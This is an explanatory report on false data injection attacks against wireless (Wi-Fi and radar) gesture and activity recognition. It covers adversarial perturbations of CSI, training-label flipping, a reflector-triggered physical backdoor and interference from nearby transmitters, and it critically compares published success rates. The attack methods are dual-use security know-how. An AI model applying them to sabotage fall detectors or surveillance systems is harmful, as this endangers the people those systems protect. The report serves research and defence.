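# False data injection attacks on gesture and activity recognition from wireless signals

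## How does a wireless signal become a gesture or activity label, and where can false data enter?

Wireless sensing uses radio signals to find out what is happening in a room. People, furniture and walls reflect radio waves, so when a person moves, the signal at a nearby receiver changes. Software can learn to match those changes to movements. Human activity recognition (HAR) does this for whole-body activities such as walking or falling, and gesture recognition does it for hand and arm movements such as a push or a swipe. Much of the appeal is that the person doesn't have to carry a device or face a camera.

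A false data injection attack on such a system adds or substitutes signals or data so that the software produces a wrong result. The software might report a fall that never happened or miss a real one. The problem has become more practical as the technology leaves the laboratory. Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* that companies already sell home security products that use Wi-Fi sensing, and that the IEEE 802.11bf amendment makes sensing a native function of the Wi-Fi standard.

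### From a moving hand to a label

Suppose someone pushes a hand towards a laptop while a router across the room sends ordinary Wi-Fi packets. Some of the radio waves travel straight to the laptop, while others first bounce off the wall, the table or the moving hand. The laptop's antenna picks up the sum of these copies of the signal, each weakened and delayed by its own route.

To decode a packet, the laptop must work out how the room changed the signal. Each packet therefore opens with a preamble, which contains reference symbols that the sender and receiver already know. *MotionQ* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a study of Wi-Fi gesture recognition, writes the received signal as Y = HX + N, where X is the signal the router sent, H is the effect of the channel and N is noise. The laptop knows X and measures Y, so it can estimate H for each subcarrier, one of the narrow frequencies into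 which Wi-Fi divides its band. Engineers designed this step for communication, but sensing systems also use its result, the channel state information (CSI), which consists of one amplitude and one phase for every subcarrier and every pair of antennas.

Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, a survey of the field, give the channel as a sum of paths:

H(f,t) = Σ αᵢ e^(−j2πfτᵢ)

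Here αᵢ is the attenuation of path i, τᵢ is its delay, and the exponential turns the delay into a phase at frequency f. When somebody moves, some of the delays change. *Subject-independent Human Pose Image Construction with Commodity Wi-Fi* (2020) therefore splits the sum into H_s + H_d. The static part H_s contains the direct path and the reflections from walls and furniture. The dynamic part H_d contains the reflections from the moving body, which a gesture recogniser relies on.

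A moving hand makes the amplitude of the CSI rise and fall at a rate that depends on how fast the reflected path changes length. At 5 GHz the wavelength is the speed of light divided by the frequency, 3 × 10⁸ / 5 × 10⁹ = 0.06 m, so each time the path from router to hand to laptop grows or shrinks by 6 cm, its phase turns through a full circle. If the path length changes at 1 m/s, the phase turns 1/0.06 ≈ 17 times a second, a Doppler shift of 17 Hz. That is tiny compared with the 5 GHz carrier, but the moving path alternately reinforces and weakens the static ones, so the amplitude also varies at 17 Hz. With an echo a tenth as strong as the static part, the amplitude would swing between 0.9 and 1.1 times its resting value. Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection*, do the same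 calculation for 1.5 m/s and get 25 Hz.

The 1 m/s in this example is the rate at which the path length changes, which may differ from the hand's speed. The path runs from the router to the hand and then to the laptop. If the two devices stood side by side and the hand moved straight at them at 1 m/s, both parts of the path would shorten and the shift would double to about 33 Hz. If the hand moved along an ellipse with the devices at its foci, the path length would stay constant and the shift would be zero at any hand speed. *MotionQ* describes what a Wi-Fi link observes as "a geometry-dependent projection" of a motion. *Beyond Physical Labels* (2026) explains that CSI mainly captures changes in path length, so different gestures can produce similar CSI and the same gesture can produce different CSI. An attacker therefore has less to fake than someone forging a video, because producing the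 right changes in path length is enough, even with no hand present. Extra receivers make this harder, since each measures its own projection and the forgery has to fit all of them.

Raw CSI also contains hardware errors and noise. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025) describes a processing chain in which software first corrects the phase, filters out noise and normalises the values. The software may then compute features that bring out the motion, for example with a short-time Fourier transform, which gives the strength of each Doppler frequency over time. A classifier turns the features into a label.

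The classifier can be simple enough to need no training, like the one described in *ICI-Free Channel Estimation and Wireless Gesture Recognition Based on Cellular Signals* (2024). A filter keeps only frequency shifts between 3 and 20 Hz, which in that cellular set-up is wide enough for a hand moving at 1 m/s. The software then finds the strongest frequency in each short window at each of two receivers. A push or a pull produces shifts of the same sign at both receivers, and that sign distinguishes push from pull. A slide to the left or right produces shifts of opposite signs.

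Most current systems instead use a neural network, which learns from labelled recordings. In one of the datasets that Gopalakrishnan and Hailes use, each input has 3 channels by 114 subcarriers by 250 time steps, or 85,500 numbers, and the network assigns it to one of six activities. Many different inputs must therefore share a label, and small changes to some genuine recordings may be enough to make the network label them wrongly. In this literature, a perturbation is a change that an attacker adds to a signal or to data to cause such an error.

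### Two other sources of measurements

Some systems use beamforming feedback information (BFI) instead of CSI. A router with several antennas can aim its signal at a device only if the device first reports on the channel. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe this exchange in *Beamforming Feedback as a Novel Attack Surface for Wi-Fi Physical-Layer Security*. The access point announces a measurement and sends an empty sounding packet. The device estimates the CSI from this packet and factorises the matrix for each subcarrier by singular value decomposition, H = U S V†. It keeps only the leading columns of V, which describe the useful directions for the beam, and removes a reference phase from each column. It then encodes the result as a set of angles and sends these to the access point.

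The report travels without encryption, so any device in range can read it. It omits U and the original phases, so nobody can recover the CSI simply by reversing the compression, but the same researchers reconstructed it well enough to defeat security schemes that rely on it. Their success rate was above 93% on the first attempt where the device had a single antenna. Those schemes authenticated devices or users and generated secret keys, so the figure does not measure attacks on gesture labels. BFI matters for false data injection because an attacker may want to falsify it as an input, and because an eavesdropper can use it to observe the victim's channel.

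Radar usually sends and receives from the same unit. The common type for sensing people, frequency-modulated continuous-wave radar, sends chirps whose frequency rises steadily. It calculates distance from the frequency difference between the outgoing chirp and its echo, and velocity from how the echo's phase changes from one chirp to the next. The remaining steps to produce a label resemble those for Wi-Fi.

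### The entry points

Kortz and colleagues describe any sensing system as a chain. An event produces a signal at the sensor, the sensor turns the signal into a measurement, processing extracts features, and an inference function derives an event from them. A basic chain has no independent check that a hand moved, so false data can enter at several places.

False data can first enter through the surroundings that reflect the signal. An attacker can place a metasurface in the room, for example, which is a panel of many small reflectors whose effect on radio waves can be switched electronically. The channel then becomes H_static + H_event + H_meta. If the room is empty and H_meta changes as H_event would if someone were walking, the receiver's measurements look like those of a real person walking. The attacker cannot remove the static paths, so the forged signal has to work in combination with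 them.

False data can also enter at the transmitter. The laptop computes the channel by assuming that the router sent the standard reference symbols, so a router that alters them also alters the CSI, even if nothing in the room changes. An attacker who controls neither the router nor the furniture can still attack the channel by transmitting from nearby, which mixes a foreign signal with the genuine one. *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) groups physical attacks in a similar way, into attacks on the sensing target, the signal source and the channel.

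Once the receiver has estimated the CSI, it is stored or streamed like any other data. *SecureSense* (2022) considers attackers who break into the communication system or the operating system of a networked device and tamper with these stored measurements. The last entry point is the training set. An attacker who inserts false recordings or swaps the labels on genuine ones corrupts what the classifier learns. Han and colleagues note that this damage lasts, whereas a perturbation at recognition time affects only the input that contains it.

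A digital attack changes stored measurements or training data, while an over-the-air attack changes the radio signal before the victim's receiver measures it. A digital attacker can change any value directly, but an over-the-air attacker has to get the intended change through walls, echoes, antennas and the receiver's own corrections. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes first edited recorded CSI directly, which they treat as an upper bound on the possible disruption. They then repeated the attacks with perturbations that had to vary across frequency, time and antennas roughly as a real indoor channel does. When the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier, these constraints reduced the mean success rate against activity recognition from 75.4% to 19.3% on recordings from real homes and offices with commercial devices, and from 53.5% to 27.1% on laboratory recordings. Results varied widely between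 models and settings, and the experiment approximated the radio channel mathematically without transmitting any signals. Still, a high success rate on edited recordings is poor evidence that an attack would work over the air.

### What counts as false data injection

The term "false data injection" is older than Wi-Fi gesture recognition. It comes from research on sensor networks, in which many small unattended devices pass readings to a base station. In *Statistical En-route Filtering in Large Scale Sensor Networks*, Ye, Luo and colleagues worried about attackers who inject false reports to cause false alarms and drain batteries. Zhu, Setia and colleagues (2004) use the term "false data injection attacks" in *An interleaved hop-by-hop authentication scheme for filtering of injected false data*. They observe that standard authentication fails once the attacker has compromised even one sensor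 node, because the false reading then comes from a legitimate member of the network.

Peng Ning, one of the 2004 authors, later applied the idea to power grids. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) studies control centres that estimate the state x of a grid from meter readings z = Hx + e, where H here describes the grid and e is measurement error. The centre computes an estimate x̂ and raises an alarm if the misfit, the size of z − Hx̂, exceeds a threshold. An attacker who knows H can choose any error c and add Hc to the readings. The estimate becomes x̂ + c, but z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) still equals z − Hx̂, so the misfit does not change. The attack doesn't trigger the alarm because the false readings agree with one another. In simulations of a grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed to control only 10 to place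 a specific error in one variable. The attacker also had to know the grid's current layout and get access to the meters, both of which the paper calls nontrivial.

Wireless recognition has no such fixed equation to satisfy, and papers on it mostly use the terms adversarial, perturbation or spoofing attacks. In each case, an attacker plants inputs that the system accepts as genuine and that change its result. These inputs can be physical signals as well as edited numbers, since a false echo becomes false data once the receiver measures it.

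Eavesdropping can seriously invade privacy, but it falls outside the definition of false data injection because it doesn't change the victim's data. For example, *Et Tu Alexa?* (2018) describes a passive device that listens to signals from other people's Wi-Fi equipment to detect which rooms are occupied, with a detection rate of 99.7% at a false positive rate of about 11%.

Jamming falls within the scope of this report when it changes a recognition result. An attacker who floods the band so that no CSI arrives stops the service but does not falsify any data. However, Han and colleagues describe work in which carefully timed jamming knocks out selected packets, and the resulting gaps distort the CSI so that the system mistakes one activity for another. The effect also depends on the victim's software. If a monitor treats missing packets as a lack of movement instead of reporting a fault,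 even plain jamming can cause it to miss a fall.

The definition also doesn't depend on motive. Kim and colleagues present their attack system, GRAW, as a privacy tool in which a user's own router perturbs the signal so that a malicious device in the home cannot recognise what people are doing. The same technique would sabotage a fall detector that relied on the router's signal.

### What the attacker wants and knows

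An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen label. Untargeted attacks are therefore easier. Making the classifier mislabel a "push" gesture takes less control than making it output "push" when nobody has moved.

Kortz and colleagues also grade forgeries by how closely they match a genuine event. At the inference level, only the final label matches the event that the attacker wants to fake. At the feature level, the extracted features match too. At the measurement level, the CSI itself is indistinguishable from that of a genuine event, given the sensor's quality. A measurement-level forgery would work against any classifier, and no check of the CSI alone could expose it.

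Attacks are usually classed as white-box or black-box, depending on what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, which Gopalakrishnan and Hailes take to mean its architecture, settings and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know these and may have to learn from the model's outputs or train a surrogate model, developing a perturbation on this substitute and hoping it also works on the target.

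These grades leave out much of what a radio attacker may need to know, such as when the classifier starts listening, for how long and how many times a second. Kim and colleagues compare attacks by whether they require knowledge of four things: the classifier, the stretch of CSI it analyses, the duration of the activity and the sampling rate. By their count, five of six earlier attacks required all four, the sixth did not require knowledge of the classifier, and GRAW requires none. This count is open to dispute, since Han and colleagues call WiCAM, one of the five, a black-box attack because it works through a surrogate network. GRAW's "zero knowledge" refers to the target model, and the attack still requires labelled CSI recordings of the activities and control over the router's preamble. The attacker described by Kortz and colleagues likewise knows nothing about the victim's software but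 can enter the room, inspect the equipment and install a panel.

### Why two success rates may not be comparable

Almost every paper reports an attack success rate, but papers calculate it differently. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 test gestures correctly, and an untargeted attack reduces that to 40, all among the original 80. The success rate is 50% if it counts only gestures that were labeled correctly before the attack, and 60% if it counts every wrong label after the attack. It is 45% if it counts every changed label, because 5 of the 20 gestures that were already mislabeled receive a different wrong label. Suppose also that 15 of the 100 gestures end up labeled "push", although nobody in the test pushed. The rate is then 15% if success means producing the label "push", as it would for a targeted attacker who wanted that label.

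| Definition of success | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all samples with a wrong label | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Relative fall in accuracy, (A₀ − A)/A₀ | (0.80 − 0.40) / 0.80 | 50% |
| Share of all samples with a changed label | (40 + 5) / 100 | 45% |
| Share of all samples with the chosen label | 15 / 100 | 15% |

Kim and colleagues use the relative fall in accuracy, (A₀ − A)/A₀, where A₀ is the accuracy without the attack and A is the accuracy under it. The share of misclassified samples also includes errors that a weak classifier makes without an attack. In this example, that share is 20% with no attack, while the relative fall is zero. Some researchers exclude these errors by counting only samples that the classifier labels correctly without the attack.

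The relative fall in accuracy does not reach 100% when a classifier becomes useless. With six activities, guessing is right one time in six. If accuracy drops from 95% to that level, the relative fall is (0.95 − 0.167)/0.95, or about 82%, even though the output no longer carries any information. Kim and colleagues mark the guessing level in their charts for that reason. In a targeted attack, some forged activities would receive the intended label by chance. Kortz and colleagues report that, in one of their settings, a classifier gave forged activities the intended label in 58% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance. This is harder to achieve than a 58% fall in accuracy.

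Average accuracy can also hide failure on the one label that matters to a user, such as falls in a care home. At one perturbation strength, Kim and colleagues reduced a classifier's accuracy on falls almost to zero, while its accuracy on running dropped far less.

Kim and colleagues report the strength of the perturbation as a "perturbation-to-signal ratio" in decibels, as do Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, but the same number of decibels does not describe the same disturbance in the two papers. In the GRAW experiments, Kim and colleagues compare the amplitude of the added signal with that of the preamble at the transmitter. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes compare energies in the recorded CSI, after reception.

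## What can an attacker do with access to the stored data or the training set?

An attacker who can edit stored CSI mainly needs to find an edit that changes the label, preferably one too small to notice in the recording. With access to the training set, an attacker may not need to edit a signal.

### Finding a small edit that changes the label

For example, a classifier might have only two input features, x₁ and x₂, and compute the score 2x₁ − x₂. It outputs "push" if the score is positive and "pull" if it is negative. A genuine push with the features (0.6, 0.8) has a score of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the classifier labels it correctly. Because the weights are 2 and −1, an attacker can reduce the score by lowering x₁ and raising x₂. If the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.2, doing both gives (0.4, 1.0), with a score of 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, and the classifier outputs "pull".

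This is the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for image classifiers. A neural network has no single weight for each input value, but calculus supplies a local equivalent. Training software already computes a loss L, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. The attacker computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the input x, which gives the rate at which the loss would change with each input value. Every value then moves by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

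x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Small changes are enough because their effects add up. In the example, the score moved by 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 0.6, and every further feature would have added its own contribution. A CSI recording can contain 85,500 numbers. If a linear classifier gave each of them a weight of magnitude 0.01, changing each number by only 0.001 could move the score by 85,500 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.855. Random noise of the same strength would typically move it by about 0.003, because most of the positive and negative contributions would cancel. A classifier can therefore be robust to random noise and still fail against an equally weak perturbation designed to mislead it.

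The gradient approximates a neural network's response accurately only near the original input, because the response is nonlinear. The iterative form of the method, usually called projected gradient descent, therefore takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If the edit exceeds the permitted size, the software scales it back to the limit. The smaller steps don't help in the two-feature example, where the slope is the same everywhere, but against a neural network they often find errors that a single large step misses.

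Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner turned the problem round. Their method looks for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen label, by minimising

‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ)

where g is positive as long as some other label scores higher than the chosen one, and zero once the chosen label wins. The constant c sets how much the search cares about the label compared with the size of the change, and the attacker tries several values. In the example, the smallest change that reaches the boundary is (−0.16, +0.08), and anything slightly larger flips the label. Its length is 0.18, compared with 0.28 for the edit above. It alters x₁ twice as much as x₂ because x₁ has twice the weight. The price of the smaller edit is a longer search.

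These methods need the gradient of a model, so the attacker must either know the target classifier or train a surrogate. Researchers began applying them to wireless recognition several years after the first work on images. Yang and colleagues examined activity recognition from Doppler data in 2020, and Ambalkar and colleagues did the same for Wi-Fi CSI in 2021. In 2022, Xu and colleagues presented WiCAM, which uses a surrogate network to select where in the CSI to place the perturbation. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes count it among the few attacks that account for how signals travel and how receivers process them. They also found that the results of earlier demonstrations are hard to compare because the set-ups, model sizes and assumptions about the attacker differed widely, so they ran a common test.

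### One test across five classifiers

The test covered five neural networks. The simplest was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which treats the recording as one long list of numbers. LeNet is a small network that detects local patterns, and ResNet18 is a much deeper network of the same type. A BiLSTM processes the recording as a sequence, and TimeSformer relates distant parts of it using attention, a mechanism also used in large language models.

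Gopalakrishnan and Hailes trained each network on four sets of recordings. Two sets are laboratory recordings from the NTU-Fi collection. One has 1,200 recordings of six activities, and the other has 840 recordings of 14 people for the network to identify. The other two sets were recorded in real homes and offices and come from the CSI-Bench collection. They have 22,636 recordings of five activities and 11,485 of five people. All the networks took the amplitude of the CSI as input.

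The researchers limited the perturbation's energy to 0.01%, 1%, 10% or about 32% of the recording's energy. In the white-box attack, they computed a separate perturbation for each recording, using an iterative search with an automatic step size that took 100 steps from each of five random starting points. In the transfer attack, they ran the search on one network and tested the result on another trained on the same data. They also computed universal perturbations, single patterns that an attacker can add to any recording without having seen it first.

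The table gives success rates for perturbations with 10% of the recording's energy. The rates are averaged over the networks, and over perturbations with and without the physical constraints that make them resemble real radio signals.

| Attack | Activities, NTU-Fi | Activities, CSI-Bench | People, NTU-Fi | People, CSI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, one perturbation per recording | 58.9% | 59.2% | 11.4% | 1.4% |
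| Transfer from another network | 7.7% | 13.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Universal perturbation | 44.7% | 46.4% | 0.4% | 5.5% |

When the attacker did not know the model and had to use a surrogate, the success rate against activity recognition dropped from nearly 60% to 13% or less, even though the surrogate was trained on the same recordings as the target. A real attacker might not have those recordings. With 1% of the energy, this transfer attack succeeded in 2.1% of cases on NTU-Fi and 3.6% on CSI-Bench.

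With a universal perturbation, the attacker doesn't need to know the recording, which is an advantage against live data, but still needs a model. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes class universal perturbations as black-box attacks, but their method computes the pattern from the gradient of a classifier's loss, and they report no separate surrogate for it.

The contrast between activities and people is harder to interpret because Gopalakrishnan and Hailes used untargeted attacks on activity recognition and targeted ones on person identification. They conclude that person identification inherently resists these attacks, but targeted attacks would be harder even if the two classifiers were equally fragile. Their results show that impersonating a chosen person was difficult in these data, but not whether an identification system is harder to confuse than an activity recogniser. The results also don't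 show how often an attacker could turn a fall into one chosen activity, such as sitting down.

There is also reason to doubt Gopalakrishnan and Hailes's recommendation of simple architectures, which rests partly on the MLP's results on the NTU-Fi activities. The MLP looked by far the most robust network there, with a mean white-box attack success rate of 4.2% compared with 60.6% for TimeSformer, but universal perturbations fooled it in 34.3% of cases. A perturbation designed for one recording should do at least as well as a shared pattern of the same strength. The white-box average includes weaker perturbations, but the MLP's results varied too little for this to explain the gap. Part of the gap may come from scaling, because the shared pattern's strength depended on the average recording, which makes it relatively strong on quiet ones. The search for individual perturbations may also have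 got stuck, a common problem with gradient methods, in which case the MLP is less robust than it appears.

On CSI-Bench, physical constraints raised the mean success rate against person identification from 2.2% to 5.4%, even though an unconstrained attacker could have used every one of the constrained perturbations. The unconstrained search evidently missed some that would have worked. These success rates therefore measure only what one search found, and a better search could succeed more often.

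### What physical constraints change

The constraints follow from how radio waves behave. A real echo affects neighbouring subcarriers together, so the software spreads the perturbation across them. It also smooths the perturbation over time, because bodies move gradually, and correlates it between antennas, because they receive overlapping paths. A penalty discourages edited recordings whose overall statistics differ from genuine ones.

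These steps cut the success of universal perturbations against activity recognition from 72.3% to 20.5% on CSI-Bench and from 59.1% to 30.3% on NTU-Fi. The success of transfer attacks, averaged over all four strengths, fell from 14.4% to 5.0% and from 8.8% to 3.5%, respectively. Some pairings of network and data remained much more vulnerable than these averages. White-box attacks on LeNet with the NTU-Fi activities still succeeded in 51.2% of cases under the constraints, compared with 96.9% without them.

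Gopalakrishnan and Hailes add that the constraints increase the attacker's computing time, which for LeNet rose from 104 to 279 milliseconds per recording. The extra time may matter to someone altering a live signal, but it would hardly deter someone editing stored data.

A digital attacker does not need to obey the constraints, so the unconstrained rates apply unless the system checks whether incoming CSI is physically plausible.

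The results also come from fairly raw CSI that was already segmented into single activities. A system that first computes Doppler features, or that has to find the start of a gesture in a continuous stream, could be more robust or less robust. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes did not test either kind of system.

### False labels in the training set

In a label-flipping attack, the attacker changes what a classifier learns without computing any gradients. They leave the recordings alone and change some of the labels, for example from "push" to "pull". A person checking photographs would quickly notice a cat labelled as a dog, but flipped labels are harder to spot in radar data. Singha, Bi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping* that a person can't easily tell a push from a pull by looking at the heatmaps.

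The researchers tested the attack on a millimetre-wave radar, which uses wavelengths of roughly a centimetre or less. The radar recorded 25 volunteers making six hand movements: push, pull, slide left, slide right, and clockwise and anticlockwise turns. The researchers trained the classifier on 6,300 recordings from four rooms and tested it on 2,250 from a fifth.

Singha and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the false labels:

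- **Random flips** replace a label with any other.
- **Across-trajectory flips** use a movement that follows a different path, so that a push becomes a slide.
- **Inner-trajectory flips** use the movement that follows the same path in the opposite direction, so that a push becomes a pull. The researchers suggest that an attacker might prefer these because they are easier to hide.

The researchers applied each attack to two versions of the classifier. One learned directly to assign labels and reached 96.43% accuracy on clean data. The other used supervised contrastive learning, which first trains a network to place recordings with the same label close together and those with different labels far apart. A simple classifier then assigns labels from these positions. This version reached 97.92%.

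With 20% of the labels flipped at random, the accuracy of both fell to around 70%. The contrastive version was better on clean data but deteriorated faster, because it learns from pairs and a false label spoils every pair it enters. If 20% of the labels in six equally large classes are false at random, two recordings with the same label show the same movement with probability 0.8² + 5 × 0.04² = 0.648. About 35% of the pairs that the network pulls together therefore show different movements. With 40% false labels, the figure is 61%, and Singha and colleagues found the six movements almost completely intermingled in the network's internal representation.

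Random flips did the most damage to the contrastive version, followed by inner-trajectory and then across-trajectory flips. Swapping two labels in both directions did more damage than changing one into the other, because it corrupted more classes. Two-way swaps across trajectories made both versions nearly unusable once more than 30% of the labels were false.

The ranking changes if the operator cleans the data. Singha and colleagues built a defence that first groups recordings by similarity without using their labels. It then finds the most common label among each recording's 250 nearest neighbours and relies mainly on recordings whose label fits that of their neighbours. Accuracy stayed above 90% under all three attacks when 40% of the labels were false, and under random flips even when 80% were false.

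The last result follows from the way random flips spread across the wrong labels. With six classes and 80% random flips, 20% of the recordings of a push still carry the label "push", while each of the five wrong labels gets 16%. Among 250 neighbours, that gives about 50 votes for "push" and 40 for each wrong label. If an attacker always changes "push" to "pull", all the false votes go to one label, and the vote is tied once half the labels are false. Fixed flips of this kind caused larger errors in the defended classifier than random ones. Singha and colleagues describe results for fixed flips only up to 40%, below the 50% that would tie the vote.

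Wearable sensors offer a comparison, although they measure motion directly, without a radio channel. In *Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System*, Shahid, Imteaj and colleagues (2022) randomly flipped labels in a public collection of smartphone recordings from 30 volunteers. A multilayer perceptron's accuracy fell from 94% to 77% with 5% false labels and to 39% with 15%. The accuracy of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, fell from 92% to 84% and 56% at the same levels.

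This decline is far steeper than the one in the radar experiment. It is also surprising, because with 15% of labels flipped at random, most recordings of every activity still have the correct label. It is safest to assume that the percentage of poisoned data that ruins one system is a poor guide to what would ruin another.

### Backdoors

The operator may notice general label flipping because it makes the model less accurate. A backdoor is meant to leave ordinary performance intact and cause errors only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. *BadHMP* (2024), a study of backdoors in software that predicts human movement, traces the most popular version to an attack on image classifiers called BadNets. The attacker stamps a tiny pattern on the corner of some training images and gives them all the same false label. The network learns to associate the pattern with that label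 and applies it to any later image that contains the pattern. In "clean-label" variants, the attacker hides the trigger in images without changing their labels, so checking the labels doesn't expose the attack.

*Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition* (Bi, Singha and colleagues, 2025) adapts this idea to radar. Earlier digital attacks on radar recognition relied on editing data inside the victim's system. Bi and colleagues assume the attacker can only contribute recordings to the training set. The trigger is a small metal reflector, which the attacker later wears while moving in front of the radar, so false data enters first as poisoned training samples and then as a physical echo.

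Each gesture in this system consists of 32 successive heatmaps, or frames, and the attacker wants to alter only a few of them when preparing the training samples. To choose these frames, Bi and colleagues first train a surrogate model on clean data. They then use SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output, to find the frames that contribute most.

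The attacker uses a simulation of radar reflections to predict where on the body a reflector would strongly change the network's features while leaving the heatmaps almost the same. The best position varies from frame to frame, but a reflector attached to a person has to stay in one place, so the attacker chooses a compromise position that favours the important frames. Finally, the attacker replaces the important frames in otherwise clean recordings and adds the false label.

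The researchers built their prototype from 8,640 recordings of three people in a dormitory hallway. It recognised six hand gestures with 99.42% accuracy. They carried out the attack in a classroom and averaged the results over 30 training runs. With eight altered frames per poisoned recording and an injection rate of 0.4, the system mistook a push for a pull, or a left swipe for a right swipe, in more than 80% of attempts. Turning a push into an unrelated gesture was harder, with success rates above 60% for a right swipe and above 70% for an anticlockwise turn. Many of the failed attempts still produced another wrong label, which brought the total share of misclassified attempts to between 85% and 90%.

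In a separate comparison, optimising both the reflector's position and the choice of frames to alter raised the attack's success rate from 48% to 84%. The rate was 66% when the reflector was poorly placed, and 57% when the first eight frames were altered instead of the most important ones. Hiding the reflector under clothing lowered the rate only slightly, to 82%, because the radar signal passes through fabric.

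Bi and colleagues also tested angles and distances that were missing from the training data. The backdoor worked at every angle and failed only occasionally at some distances. But they picked their best model for this test, so the result isn't comparable with the averages.

They describe the attack as highly stealthy because accuracy on ordinary gestures stayed at about 95% in the push-to-pull attack and about 90% in the swipe attack. That description is generous, since the error rate rose from 0.6% in the clean prototype to about 5% or 10%, an increase of roughly nine or seventeen times. An operator who knew the clean figure would probably investigate, but one who had only ever trained on the poisoned data would have nothing to compare it with.

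The experiment also covers a narrower threat than the word "backdoor" may suggest, because the person making the gesture wore the reflector in every test. This fits an intruder who wants a surveillance system to misread their own movements. To falsify someone else's activity, an attacker would need to place the reflector in the room, which Bi and colleagues mention but don't test.

They expect the attack to carry over to other wireless systems, including Wi-Fi, but that needs a separate test. Their radar has a wavelength of about 4 mm, so even a small piece of metal reflects it strongly. At 5 GHz the wavelength is 6 cm, about as large as the reflector, and an ordinary Wi-Fi link doesn't provide detailed information about where on the body an echo came from. Researchers have planted backdoors in models that use CSI to locate a device, but that is a different task from labelling a movement.

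*Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (2025), again cited only for comparison, describes targeted backdoors in activity and gait recognition from wearable sensors. The attacker did not modify the classifier and did not need its parameters or the whole training set. In tests, three established countermeasures largely failed to detect or weaken the attack: adversarial training, pruning the network, and searching for suspicious clusters in the network's internal activity.

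### Can the attacker reach the data?

All of these attacks require some access to data. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes assume that an attacker who edits data at recognition time has compromised the device that processes the CSI, through malicious software or tampered hardware, and can change the measurements just before they reach the classifier.

An attacker with malicious software on the device has simpler options than computing a perturbation. They could replace the live CSI with an old recording of an empty room, which takes no knowledge of the model and would look genuine because the recording is real. If the software also controls the output, it can just overwrite the label. A computed perturbation is useful mainly to an attacker who can alter the measurements slightly but can't replace them, and few break-ins would impose that limit. The white-box experiments are therefore more informative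 about how fragile the classifiers are than about how someone would attack a compromised device. This objection doesn't apply to over-the-air attacks such as GRAW, by Kim and colleagues, which need no access to the CSI on the victim's device.

Access to training data seems more plausible, because training a recogniser takes many recordings of many people. Singha and colleagues list three routes. The people an operator hires to collect and label recordings could deliberately mislabel them. The operator could acquire tampered data from users or online platforms. Or the operator could outsource the training to a company that poisons the data.

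How much damage one person could do depends on how much of the training data they supply. If the 25 volunteers in the radar experiment had each supplied and labelled the same number of recordings, one dishonest volunteer could have falsified 4% of the labels. Five would have had to work together to falsify the 20% that brought accuracy down to about 70%. This limit doesn't apply to a company that trains the model, or to someone who can open many accounts on a platform that accepts recordings from the public.

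Bi and colleagues write that the attacker in their backdoor experiment supplies only "a small portion of poisoned samples", yet their main results use an injection rate of 0.4. Even if that rate refers only to recordings of the gesture under attack, the poisoned samples make up about 7% of the training set, because that gesture is one of six classes. The attacker must also know the architecture of the victim's network to build a good surrogate. The researchers consider this realistic because many operators support open-source software and the field uses only a few common designs.

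Shahid and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the training algorithm, the type of model and part of the training data. They concede that this "seems a bit unrealistic", but they want to study the worst case. Their experiment required less knowledge than that, because they picked the recordings and the false labels at random. Anyone who contributes training data could do the same without knowing anything about the model.

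In the label-flipping and radar backdoor experiments, the researchers poisoned their own recordings or a public collection, not the training data of a commercial product. A company could keep out dishonest contributors by recording and labelling all its training data itself, under supervision. Shahid and colleagues consider the risk of attack close to zero in that case, but note that such collections are smaller and less varied, which can bias the classifier.

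## Can a nearby transmitter change what a Wi-Fi system recognises?

An attacker who cannot reach the victim's data may still be able to place a radio within range of the victim's receiver. This attacker controls neither the router nor the laptop, and so has difficulty timing the signal. The laptop estimates the CSI from reference symbols that last only a few microseconds per packet, so at 100 packets a second they occupy less than a thousandth of the time. A signal at any other moment may damage the packet's contents but doesn't change the CSI. Transmitting continuously at high power doesn't work either, because a Wi-Fi device listens before it sends and waits while the channel is busy.

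Researchers have found that an attacker can get around this by covering whole packets with a long, weak signal, making the router wait at chosen moments, or relaying the router's own signal with an altered phase.

### Interference from another protocol

In *IS-WARS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues transmit signals over the Wi-Fi packets using ZigBee, a low-power radio standard for devices such as smart bulbs and door sensors. ZigBee shares the 2.4 GHz band with Wi-Fi but sends data much more slowly, so one ZigBee packet can last longer than a Wi-Fi packet, including its preamble. Each ZigBee channel is a tenth as wide as a Wi-Fi channel, but an attacker can use several channels to affect more subcarriers.

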